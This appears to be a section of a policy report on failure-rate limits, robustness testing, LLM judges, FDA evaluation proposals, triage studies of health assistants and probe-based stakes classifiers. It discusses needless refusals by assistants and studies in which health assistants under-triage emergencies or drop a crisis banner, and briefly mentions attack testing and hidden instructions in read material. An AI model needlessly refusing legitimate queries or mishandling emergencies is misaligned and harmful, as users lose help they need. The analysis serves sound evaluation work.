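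The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects a third edition of the standard in early 2027 to replace the current one from 2010, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3* records that voting on one part closed in November 2026. The draft scope posted by BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI techniques into classes. It covers the first class directly and the second only together with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

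Device law mostly sets no failure rates for its classes, and IEC 62304 sets none for its software classes. The FDA can set a performance standard for a single type of device, which is easier because all products of that type do much the same job. A shared failure rate for a whole class would mean little, because devices as different as a scalpel and a stroke detector fail in very different ways. Queries within one tier also vary, but the rule about relying on the answer gives them a common definition of failure.

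### Which kinds of robustness each tier should cover

A failure rate depends on which queries the evaluator counts. An assistant might fail 0.02% of neatly typed dose questions but 1% of those with a misspelt drug name. Xian and colleagues call a list of test conditions a robustness specification. They sketch one for their pharmacy chatbot and another for a tool that drafts reports from MRI scans. The MRI specification covers scanners from the ten leading vendors, common image defects, and conversations of up to 15 turns that compare up to five images.

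They don't vary the specification by stakes. The table shows one way to do this for a chat assistant, using several of the kinds of robustness they define.

| Kind of robustness | Ordinary tier | High-stakes tier |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and typos | The average over all wordings meets the limit | No question fails in most of its wordings |
| Missing information | The assistant may guess | The assistant asks, or declines if the user won't say |
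| Different groups of users | The developer reports any gaps | Every large group meets the limit |
| False medical facts in the query | No separate test | The assistant notices the error before it advises |
| Changes over time | The developer retests each new model | The developer also retests when medical advice changes |
| Hostile input | Basic tests | A separate limit for attacks |

The row on groups matters because an average can hide a badly served minority. Suppose 5% of high-stakes queries are in Spanish and the assistant fails 0.3% of them, while it fails 0.012% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.026%, which meets the limit, but Spanish speakers get dangerous answers 25 times as often. The standard would have to name the groups in advance, because with enough small groups, some would exceed the limit by chance.

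Xian and colleagues cite tests of false facts in which researchers gave a model a wrong patient history, reversed a scientific finding or swapped one medical term for another. A user could easily make the same kind of mistake by confusing two insulins with similar names. The same mix-up in a request for a limerick would do no harm, so the ordinary tier doesn't need this test.

Hostile input needs its own limit because attackers choose how often to attack. An evaluator can estimate what share of real queries contain typos, but an attacker who finds a phrase that works can send it a million times. The limit for attacks might therefore be a minimum number of attempts before a skilled tester succeeds, instead of a maximum share of queries that may fail.

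### What Article 15 requires

The EU AI Act also sets robustness requirements, but without numerical limits. Article 15, as reproduced by AESIA, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which makers may address with backups or plans for failing safely. Systems that keep learning after release must control feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. A separate paragraph requires resilience against attacks, which the Act treats as cybersecurity. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for measurement.

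*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* finds a tension between the phrases "appropriate level" and "as resilient as possible". Suppose an appropriate level for insulin questions is a failure rate of 0.027%, and a developer has reached 0.02% but could reach 0.01% with another six months of work. The system meets the appropriate level but isn't as resilient as possible. The paper connects "appropriate level" to Article 9 of the Act, under which the risk that remains after safeguards must be acceptable. The tolerable harms in the formula would put a number on that acceptable risk.

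The same paper notes that the Act doesn't define "consistently". This matters in the running example, which allows 1,000 high-stakes failures a year for an assistant that gets 10,000 high-stakes queries a day. After a faulty update, the assistant could fail 10% of those queries for a day, then none for the rest of the year, and still meet the limit. A standard should apply the limit to each release, or to a much shorter period than a year.

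The Act covers uses as different as exam marking and emergency triage, which is a reason to leave numbers out of it, but someone still has to choose an acceptable failure rate for each use. AESIA's guidance leaves that choice to the developer, who sets robustness goals and repeats experiments until the system meets them. In one of its examples, a system screens complaints for false reports, and the developer randomly changes 5% of the words to see whether the classification holds. The guidance describes dismissing a true complaint as especially serious but sets no limit on how often the system may do it. Developers who have to meet a threshold they set themselves have a reason to make it easy to meet.

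### The standard that is supposed to fill the gap

The Act relies on harmonised standards for technical detail. Companies don't have to follow them, but those that do are legally presumed to comply with the Act. Tamponi and colleagues think the current plans won't supply enough detail on robustness. The Commission asked the standards bodies for specific, verifiable requirements, with at least a range of technical options for developers to choose from. But its research centre wants a few general requirements that are still clear enough to apply to particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues think that combination is hardly feasible.

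They propose several layers instead. A general standard would define shared terms and principles. Under it, standards for particular domains would list the disturbances to expect, depending on the use, data and type of model. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and thresholds, to which developers could propose additions. The repository would help because published benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise tests in realistic conditions, would complement the benchmarks.

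This is a good way to organise tests, and a health standard could require an insulin app's developer to include mixed-up units and misspelt drug names in its tests. It helps less with choosing the failure limit. Tamponi and colleagues say that tolerance should be lower where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions, but offer no method for deciding how much lower. The layers also follow domains, so they fit a general assistant no better than domain tiers do.

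The European standard on robustness is less advanced than it looked at the start of 2026. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described prEN 18229-2 as the draft on accuracy and robustness, and said that the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission before a public enquiry. By July, Portail Qualité listed prEN 18229-2 under the title "Transparency". Robustness is now a separate project, Part 5 of the same series, which began on 4 August 2026 according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the register of DIN, the German standards body. The entry lists no draft yet. Accuracy became Part 4 on the same day. DIN still shows the old title for Part 2, but the summary below it describes transparency.

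Work on Part 5 officially began less than 16 months before the first high-risk requirements apply in December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the requirements were postponed partly to give companies time to get the standards they need. The committee can presumably reuse text from the earlier draft, but the schedule is still tight. A related draft on risk management, prEN 18228, may matter as much for failure limits. ETUC says it includes methods for judging whether a developer's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk.

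### Harms that are hard to count

The least reliable input to the formula is the chance that a failure causes harm. A patient who injects too much insulin on the assistant's advice may recover at home and never connect the episode with the assistant. If the patient dies, the family may not know about the conversation. A regulator that waited for reliable counts of such harms would probably never set a limit.

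The regulator can still estimate the chance that a wrong dose causes serious harm by breaking it into steps. Suppose one wrong dose in five is far enough from the right one to be dangerous, half of users inject without checking, and one in ten of those who inject a dangerous dose suffers serious harm. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.5 by 0.1 gives one in 100. Clinicians can judge the first figure by reviewing wrong answers, researchers can study the second by watching what users do, and hospital records offer some evidence on the third. Each estimate will be rough, but people can debate each one separately, and the regulator can use the more cautious end of the range until it knows more.

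The limit may also need to tighten as assistants improve. If users learn to trust the answers and all stop checking them, the chance of harm doubles, so the limit falls to about 0.014%. An assistant that once met the limit could then exceed it without becoming less accurate.

### Whether a limit permits harm

A regulator that allows any product with a failure rate above zero has accepted some injuries, whether or not it states a number. Many people will find it repugnant to write down that an assistant may seriously harm 10 people a year, but a written figure at least lets patients object that 10 is too many. The formula ignores harms that the assistant prevents, such as when a patient would otherwise have guessed the dose. That could justify a looser limit, but only if the regulator had good evidence of what patients would do without the assistant. Developers would be tempted to assume that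 the alternative was always a guess.

A stronger worry is that developers will treat the limit as a target. A company with a 0.02% failure rate might know that its assistant confuses two insulins and leave the fault unfixed because it is still under the limit. The principle Brown describes, of making risks "as low as is reasonably practicable", would help. Under it, the limit is the highest failure rate a regulator will accept, and the company must still fix faults where the cost is reasonable. This would also be a sensible way to reconcile the two phrases in Article 15. Meeting the limit shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if Rogers is right that US device makers became more careful after they lost a similar defence.

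### A second limit for needless refusals

An assistant that refused every high-stakes query would meet the limit, because it would never give a wrong dose. But it would be useless to the man with the high morning readings, who might then guess at a dose. Refusals can also do direct harm, for example if someone with chest pain is told only that the assistant can't discuss medical matters.

Designers of industrial safety systems have a similar problem, because needless shutdowns are expensive even though the plant stays safe. Some therefore limit how often the system may shut the plant down without cause, as well as how often it may fail to act. An AI standard could likewise set a second limit, on needless refusals. A refusal is needless if a competent professional with the same information could have given a safe and useful answer. Replies that avoid the question should count too, or developers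 could meet the limit by replacing refusals with general advice.

The same formula gives a limit for needless refusals. Suppose one needless refusal in 10,000 leads to serious harm and the regulator tolerates 10 such harms a year. If the assistant receives 3.65 million high-stakes queries a year and should answer nearly all of them, refusing every one would lead to about 365 serious harms. The limit is therefore 10 ÷ 365, or about 2.7%. If the regulator wanted no more than 10 serious harms a year from wrong answers and refusals together, it could allow five from each, which would halve both limits.

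An assistant that never refuses but gets 0.05% of high-stakes answers wrong would break the first limit. One that gets 0.02% wrong but needlessly refuses 10% of queries would break the second. Developers can often reduce wrong answers by making the assistant refuse whenever it is unsure, but this adds needless refusals. If the assistant can't meet both limits however readily it refuses, it needs to get better at answering.

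Some refusals are right, and the standard should list them. In the specifications by Xian and colleagues, the pharmacy chatbot may refuse if a patient won't give enough information, and the MRI tool may refuse images of very poor quality. The developer of a general assistant could also declare before release that it doesn't calculate insulin doses, so that those refusals wouldn't count as needless. The assistant would then have to refuse such requests however they were worded and tell users where else to get a dose calculated. The exception shouldn't cover emergencies, because a user who has already injected 60 units needs to be told at once that this may be dangerous and that they should get urgent help.

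## Testing whether a system meets its limit

A tester can check an assistant against its failure limit by giving it a random sample of queries and counting the failures. In the running example, the limits are about 2.8% for ordinary queries and 0.027% for high-stakes ones, and checking the second takes a much larger sample. That sample costs enough to affect how a regulator would write the standard.

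### The number of tests

If an assistant fails on a share *p* of queries, it passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester chooses *n* so that an assistant exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

This gives about 107 tests for the ordinary limit and 10,933 for the high-stakes one. The number of tests needed is roughly 3 ÷ *p*. If a clinician needs five minutes to grade an answer, grading the first sample takes about nine hours and the second about 911 hours, or nearly 23 weeks of full-time work.

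The 95% confidence means that an assistant that breaks the limit would pass the test no more than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that an assistant that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how many of the assistants developers submit break it.

Both sample sizes assume that the tester sees no failures. If there is one failure, the high-stakes total has to rise to about 17,300, and there can't be a second. The last column of the table gives the chance of passing the high-stakes test for an assistant that fails half as often as the limit allows.

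| Failures allowed | Ordinary tests | High-stakes tests | Chance that the good assistant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 10,933 | 22% |
| 1 | 170 | About 17,300 | 31% |
| 2 | 226 | About 23,000 | 39% |
| 10 | About 610 | About 61,900 | 77% |

The test that allows no failures is the cheapest, but most good assistants would fail it. To have a 90% chance of passing, an assistant could fail only about once in 104,000 queries, a rate 28 times lower than the limit. A developer with a good assistant might therefore prefer to pay for the largest test.

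The tester has to choose a row before starting. If the tester plans for 10,933 tests and extends the run to 17,300 only after seeing one failure, an assistant at the limit has a second opportunity to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the system has changed and the tester should, strictly, start again from zero. Earlier results may still be useful evidence if the fix only corrected a list of drug names, but they are much weaker evidence if the developer retrained the model, since retraining can change the answers to unrelated questions.

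### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every test is independent. A tester who writes 1,093 dose questions and words each one ten ways has 10,930 tests. But if the assistant tends to get all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong, those tests give little more information than 1,093 independent ones. A perfect record would then show only that the failure rate is below about 0.27%, ten times the limit.

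The sample also has to resemble what real people send. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to assess at home. Each person had to choose a level of care and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

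When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

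Simulated patients are cheaper than human participants, but they didn't reliably match human results. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients chose the right level of care more often than people did, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. The study used models from 2024, so its percentages are out of date. Better scores on written scenarios since then don't show that the gap between a model's scores and its users' results has closed, because such scores had failed to reveal that gap.

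Random sampling won't show whether a system meets the separate limit on attacks, because a phrase that defeats the safeguards may be so rare in ordinary traffic that a sample of 10,933 queries never includes it. Skilled testers have to search for such phrases.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, so that the model recalls answers it would otherwise have got wrong. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper lists this problem, along with benchmarks that have become too easy or don't represent real use. Keeping the questions secret helps, and the law firm WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold such datasets. But if a developer takes the same secret test many times and changes the product after each score, the product will gradually fit the test, even though the developer never sees the questions.

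### Who counts the failures

Because grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, developers increasingly use a second language model as the judge. At a limit of 0.027%, even a good judge makes too many mistakes to work alone. If it wrongly fails 1% of acceptable answers, clinicians would have to recheck about 109 false failures in 10,933 tests. Missed failures are worse, since nobody rechecks an answer that passed. If the judge misses half of all failures, the test needs twice as many answers, about 21,900.

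Whether a system meets a failure limit depends on how its individual answers are labelled, and current judge models are worse at labelling answers than at ranking systems. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, two judge models put the tested systems in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but they agreed only 51.6% of the time (kappa 0.24) when labelling individual answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

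Agreement between judges can also be misleading. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examined the scoring criteria of a medical benchmark. Five judge models agreed closely on whether answers met the criteria (kappa 0.74 to 0.88). Yet by majority vote, the same five found that the criteria for 89% of the conversations omitted something that the user's message called for. For example, if no criterion covers waking up shaky and sweating, every judge may approve an answer that recommends more insulin to a man whose blood sugar is already falling too low overnight.

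*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used language models as judges in healthcare. Of these, 36 had not tested the judge for bias, and none had checked whether its judgments stayed stable over time. Li and colleagues also warn that a judge from the same model family as the assistant probably shares the assistant's gaps in knowledge. Innolitics report that the FDA paper would accept a language model as a judge if it is independent of both the device maker and the model developer. For a high-stakes tier, a tester should also have clinicians grade a random sample of the answers the judge passed, to estimate how many failures it misses.

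### Failures too rare to test for directly

Some of the assumptions in the previous section gave a high-stakes limit of 0.00027%. For that limit, the formula requires about 1.1 million tests without a failure, which would take about 91,000 hours to grade at five minutes per test.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this problem for aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so testers can't demonstrate such a rate by running the software. The paper also shows that if testers have no other reason to trust a program, a long run without failure gives only about even odds that another run of the same length will be free of failures. For the assistant in the running example, 10,933 perfect tests would give roughly even odds of getting through its first day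 of 10,000 high-stakes queries without a failure.

Testers can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on queries that are likely to go wrong. Suppose 1% of high-stakes queries mix up units of blood glucose and the assistant fails on 1% of those. These failures add 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than a third of the limit. A random sample of 10,933 high-stakes queries would include about 109 with mixed-up units and reveal roughly one failure. A targeted sample of 5,000 queries with mixed-up units would reveal about 50 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate on such queries fairly precisely. The tester could multiply that rate by the 1% share to get their contribution to the overall rate. However, testers can target mixed-up units only if somebody has thought of that problem beforehand.

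Other methods use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word it might write. A tester with access to these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular bad answer without waiting for it to appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated this chance for many queries and looked at how the highest chance in a sample rose as the sample grew. The trend was regular enough to forecast behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

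Suppose the worst of 100 dose questions has a one in 10⁹ chance of producing "take 60 units", the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁶ chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent falls by a third each time, so the tester would expect the worst of 100,000 questions to produce the dangerous answer about once in 460 tries.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two further approaches on small models. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. The other extrapolates from the model's internal scores. Both did better than random sampling, and the search method did best.

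These methods are promising for a failure that a tester can specify in advance, such as a dose above a fixed maximum. They are harder to apply to an answer that is wrong only because of something the user said three messages earlier. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same mix as the tested ones. A regulator could reasonably use these methods to find faults and reject an assistant, but the results are weak grounds for certifying that it meets a very low limit.

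### The FDA's proposed exam

The FDA's discussion paper describes what a tester might examine, though it doesn't set failure limits. The approach is based on how doctors qualify, with something like a board exam followed by supervised practice. The exam is a set of repeatable tests, which the paper calls benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, and a developer would use those that fit the product and its risk.

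Three elements cover much of what this report means by robustness. One, also called robustness, involves repeating the same query, rewording it, changing the order of the information and continuing the conversation for a long time. Another, scope, tests whether the product stays within its purpose when users try to trick it, plead with it or gradually change the subject, and when material it reads contains hidden instructions. Needless refusals also count as failures on the scope element.

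The escalation element tests whether the product detects danger and how quickly. A tester could have the man on basal insulin ask about breakfast, then exercise, and mention in his fourth message that he woke up shaky. The tester would count the messages until the product warned him about low blood sugar, and check whether it dropped the warning when he said he felt fine. A product that sent every user to hospital would also score lower.

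The other elements cover clinical knowledge, asking the right follow-up questions, calculations and units, clear communication, admitting uncertainty, and performance across groups of users. A tenth element applies to agents and includes whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

These elements make a good checklist for a high-stakes tier, and most would suit legal or financial questions with little change, but they don't set a passing score. Lenz objects that acceptance criteria should come from the product's design requirements, and that the FDA paper doesn't discuss how a developer should write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary. In Lenz's view, the paper should arguably have addressed that question before discussing risk and testing.

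### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA is also considering five ways to check a product under more realistic conditions, in rising order of rigour and of exposure to patients. In a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the product on past inputs from real patients. In shadow deployment, the product runs in a live service, but its answers stay hidden and don't affect care. Trained actors can play patients, or clinicians can judge how the product handled real cases. The last option is a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA doesn't expect every product to need one.

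Shadow deployment looks especially useful for a chat assistant. In the running example, it would collect 10,933 real high-stakes queries in little more than a day, without exposing anyone to a wrong answer from the new assistant. But it can test only one reply at a time. If the new assistant would have asked the man about symptoms overnight and the existing one didn't, nobody knows what he would have said. Actors can answer such questions, though Bean and colleagues' results with simulated patients are a reason to include some ordinary people who don't know which symptoms matter.

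WSGR report that the FDA is still asking how to choose sample sizes and whether to compare the results with a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care a patient would have had without the product. The choice could easily decide whether a system passes. If a typical clinician got 1% of such dose questions wrong, an assistant that matched the clinician would have an error rate about 37 times the limit of 0.027%. A patient whose only alternative is to guess might still be better off with that assistant. A standard could use the comparison to set the limit, but it should then require testing against that limit. Otherwise, developers will choose whichever comparison makes their product look best.

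### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health assistant, on 7 January 2026. Between 9 and 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. The assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

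Among cases with one correct level of urgency, the system was right 93.0% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% when the patient should see one within a day or two. For emergencies, it was right only 48.4% of the time, and in the other 33 of 64 answers it recommended waiting for an appointment in 24 to 48 hours. An overall score would not have shown how often it failed on emergencies, because its answers were acceptable 80% of the time on one standard version of each of the 60 cases.

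However, the 64 emergency answers came from only four cases covering two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned a man with worsening asthma and the other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the assistant made no such errors in 128 answers. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but underestimated those that were still developing.

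In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argued that much of the headline figure came from how the test asked for answers. They couldn't use ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows how often the models' answers to the four emergency cases counted as not urgent enough.

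| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

All the free-text answers that counted as errors had told the patient to see a doctor the same day. Many added conditional advice, such as to go to the emergency department if a ketone test was high. The judges had to reduce this advice to one of four levels, and they chose "an appointment within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered them appropriate and safe.

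This criticism weakens the claim that such assistants miss half of all emergencies. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, and all six tended to rate the asthma case without measurements as less urgent than an emergency. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may have given different advice in different formats. A tester should therefore use the format that users see, let the assistant ask questions, answer them from a script, and then grade its final advice.

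Another result from Ramaswamy and colleagues doesn't depend on a four-level scale. In the test case, a 27-year-old says he has thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions of this case, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. Robustness tests should find faults like this, where adding information irrelevant to the danger switches off a safeguard.

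### Whether averages hide dangerous failures

Newer tests give some support to the worry that assistants do worse where errors matter most. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three systems on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each system's 50 high-risk answers, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

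Part of that difference comes from the measure itself, since an assistant can't recommend too little care to somebody who needs none. The samples were also small. Even zero failures on 50 high-risk questions would show only that the failure rate was below about 5.8%, which is more than 200 times the high-stakes limit in the running example.

In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the best of three systems gave an acceptable level of urgency in 80% of its answers, but a complete response to a crisis in only 12 of 30. Not every system does worse on severe cases. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) ran 1,200 conversations with each of 12 health agents. One agent, built on Qwen3-Next-80B, did worst on severe cases, while some others were fairly steady across levels of severity. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence,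 a product for physicians, erred on the side of caution.

An average over repeated answers can hide failures too. HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, uses a "worst-at-k" score, the lowest score a tester should expect among *k* answers to the same question. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in ten tries is 9.6%. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the measure to 60 cases with ten answers each. The steadiest model's score dropped by about a third at the worst of ten, and the scores of Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B dropped by two-thirds. Developers have since replaced those models.

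### Less proof before release, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the product more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a model on one population, months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring continues after the model changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is serious even though Innolitics would profit from building monitoring systems.

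*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) compared the publication dates of studies with the release date of the newest model each study named. The average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median randomised trial evaluated a model that was 21 months old. Much of that delay came from researchers choosing models that developers had already discontinued, so companies could avoid some of it by testing their current product.

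The case against the trade is that patients are the first to encounter an undiscovered fault. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need premarket safety requirements like those for devices, and at least independent evidence that it handles emergencies. The recall studies of AI devices also support this case, since products without reported validation fared worse. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously offered to let postmarket data fill gaps but has been reluctant to do so in practice. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association sees gaps in how regulators monitor AI devices already in use.

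Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 high-stakes answers a day, clinicians review 100 of them, and a faulty update raises the failure rate to 0.1%. The clinicians need to review about 3,000 answers, which takes 30 days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. By then the assistant has failed about 300 users, and if one failure in 100 causes serious harm, about three of them have been seriously harmed. If the update raises the failure rate to 1%, the clinicians need only three days, but the assistant fails 100 users a day, so the expected number seriously harmed is still three. When failures are rare, the harm done before detection depends mainly on the share of answers reviewed.

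That suggests releasing the assistant to a few users first. If it serves 1% of its eventual users, it gets 100 high-stakes queries a day, and the same clinicians can review them all. They would probably see a failure by the time the assistant had made three, and the expected number of serious harms by then would be 0.03 instead of three. Reaching 10,933 answers would take 109 days, which is slow but not unreasonable for a product that advises on insulin. If the assistant only wrote limericks, a developer could release it to everyone at once and rely on complaints to find failures.

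The trade therefore looks reasonable for low tiers, but for a high tier only if the developer limits the number of users until the evidence is available. The developer would also need to agree beforehand what result would make it withdraw the product, since that decision will be harder once millions of people depend on it.

### Monitoring and supplier updates

WSGR describes three monitoring methods in the FDA paper. The maker could repeat its benchmark tests on a schedule and after any change to the model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. The maker could also look for drift, a gradual loss of performance as users, data or parts of the system change.

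Each of these methods would miss some problems. If a maker runs 1,000 fixed tests every night and an update raises the failure rate to 1%, at least one test will almost certainly fail that night. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there is about a 37% chance that none will. Clinicians who read transcripts can spot bad advice but may not notice a symptom that the user never mentioned. Drift detection can show, for instance, that more users are asking in Spanish, but not whether the answers they get are right. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring and how those systems would be evaluated. They would allow a maker to check every answer, but they would have the weaknesses of automated judges described above.

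Changes made by suppliers may be the hardest to manage. Many companies build on another company's model, which may change without their knowledge. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible protections, and Innolitics advises makers to negotiate for advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version. A maker that stays on a fixed version can test the new model while patients keep using the old one.

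For planned changes, the FDA could use a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future modifications and how it will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. Crowell & Moring point out that the plan must be part of the original application, so the maker has to prepare it while still designing the product. Such a plan suits a new version of a known model better than a switch to a different supplier. For high-stakes queries, a sensible plan would require the maker to treat any replacement of the underlying model as a new system, repeat the full test and start again with a small group of users.

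## Recognising high-stakes queries in use

The assistant in the running example gets a million queries a day, of which 10,000 are high-stakes. Query tiers require a component, the stakes classifier, that finds those 10,000 while the system runs. It sends the queries it flags down a strict path with extra safeguards and leaves the rest on the ordinary path. Its miss rate is the share of high-stakes queries it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of ordinary queries it flags.

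### Keywords, text models and probes

The simplest classifier is a list of words such as "insulin", "overdose" and "chest pain". It takes almost no compute to run, and a regulator can read it. But it flags a limerick about insulin and misses the man on 20 units of insulin who asks only "What do people usually do?" A more sophisticated analysis of word counts has limited benefit. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the word statistics of high- and low-stakes messages. On messages from other sources, it did far worse than a classifier that used the main model's internal state.

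A second language model can read the whole message instead. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) looks up stored examples that resemble a request, and a language model uses them to infer what the user wants. *FlexGuard* (2026) has a model score the severity of the user's input on a continuous scale and recommend how to handle it. Such models can take context into account, but running one on every message adds cost and delay.

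Someone still has to define what the classifier looks for, and a list of topics is too broad. For *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,077 information-seeking queries from real users, trained text classifiers on them and applied these to more than 1.8 million prompts. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number, were 0.81 to 0.83 out of 1. About 40% of messages sought information, and more than a third of those, or roughly 13% of all messages, were in risk-sensitive domains such as health, finance, law and religion. An assistant that received a million messages a day and flagged every message in these domains would send about 130,000 a day down the strict path, including "Foods high in protein", which the dataset lists under health.

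A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a message. The model already computes them to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation.

### Training a probe to detect high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues needed examples of messages where a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent pairs of situations with similar people and settings but different stakes. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and in tones from casual to angry. The researchers dropped messages whose stakes were ambiguous or were revealed by words such as "minor" or "trivial",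 leaving about 8,000.

They trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. At that layer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 8,192 numbers. The simplest of the six designs averages these numbers over the message, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. Other designs score only the last token, the highest-scoring token or the highest-scoring stretch of 40 tokens. A "softmax" probe averages the scores of all tokens but gives high-scoring ones more weight. The attention probe, which did best in development, learns separately how much each token should count:

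score = Σ *w*ₛ (*v* · *a*ₛ), where *w*ₛ = exp(*q* · *a*ₛ) ÷ Σ exp(*q* · *a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₛ is the list of numbers for token *s*. The learned weights *v* measure how high-stakes the token looks, and the learned weights *q* determine how much the token counts toward the score. A standard function converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. The probe that used only the last token consistently performed badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

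The researchers tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including doctors' conversations with patients, social media posts about mental health, and exchanges in which a model uses software tools. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes message scores above a random low-stakes one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The attention probe scored above 0.99 on new messages like those it had trained on, and averaged 0.916 on the six unfamiliar datasets. The table compares this probe with two language models that the researchers asked to classify each message.

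| Classifier | Average AUROC | Calculations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | About 16,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt | 0.877 | About 16 billion |
| Llama-3.3-70B with a prompt | 0.929 | About 140 billion |

The probe therefore uses about a million times less compute than the smaller language model, as long as the assistant runs on the model that the probe reads. A Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned (trained further) for this task tended to beat the probe, while a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B did worse.

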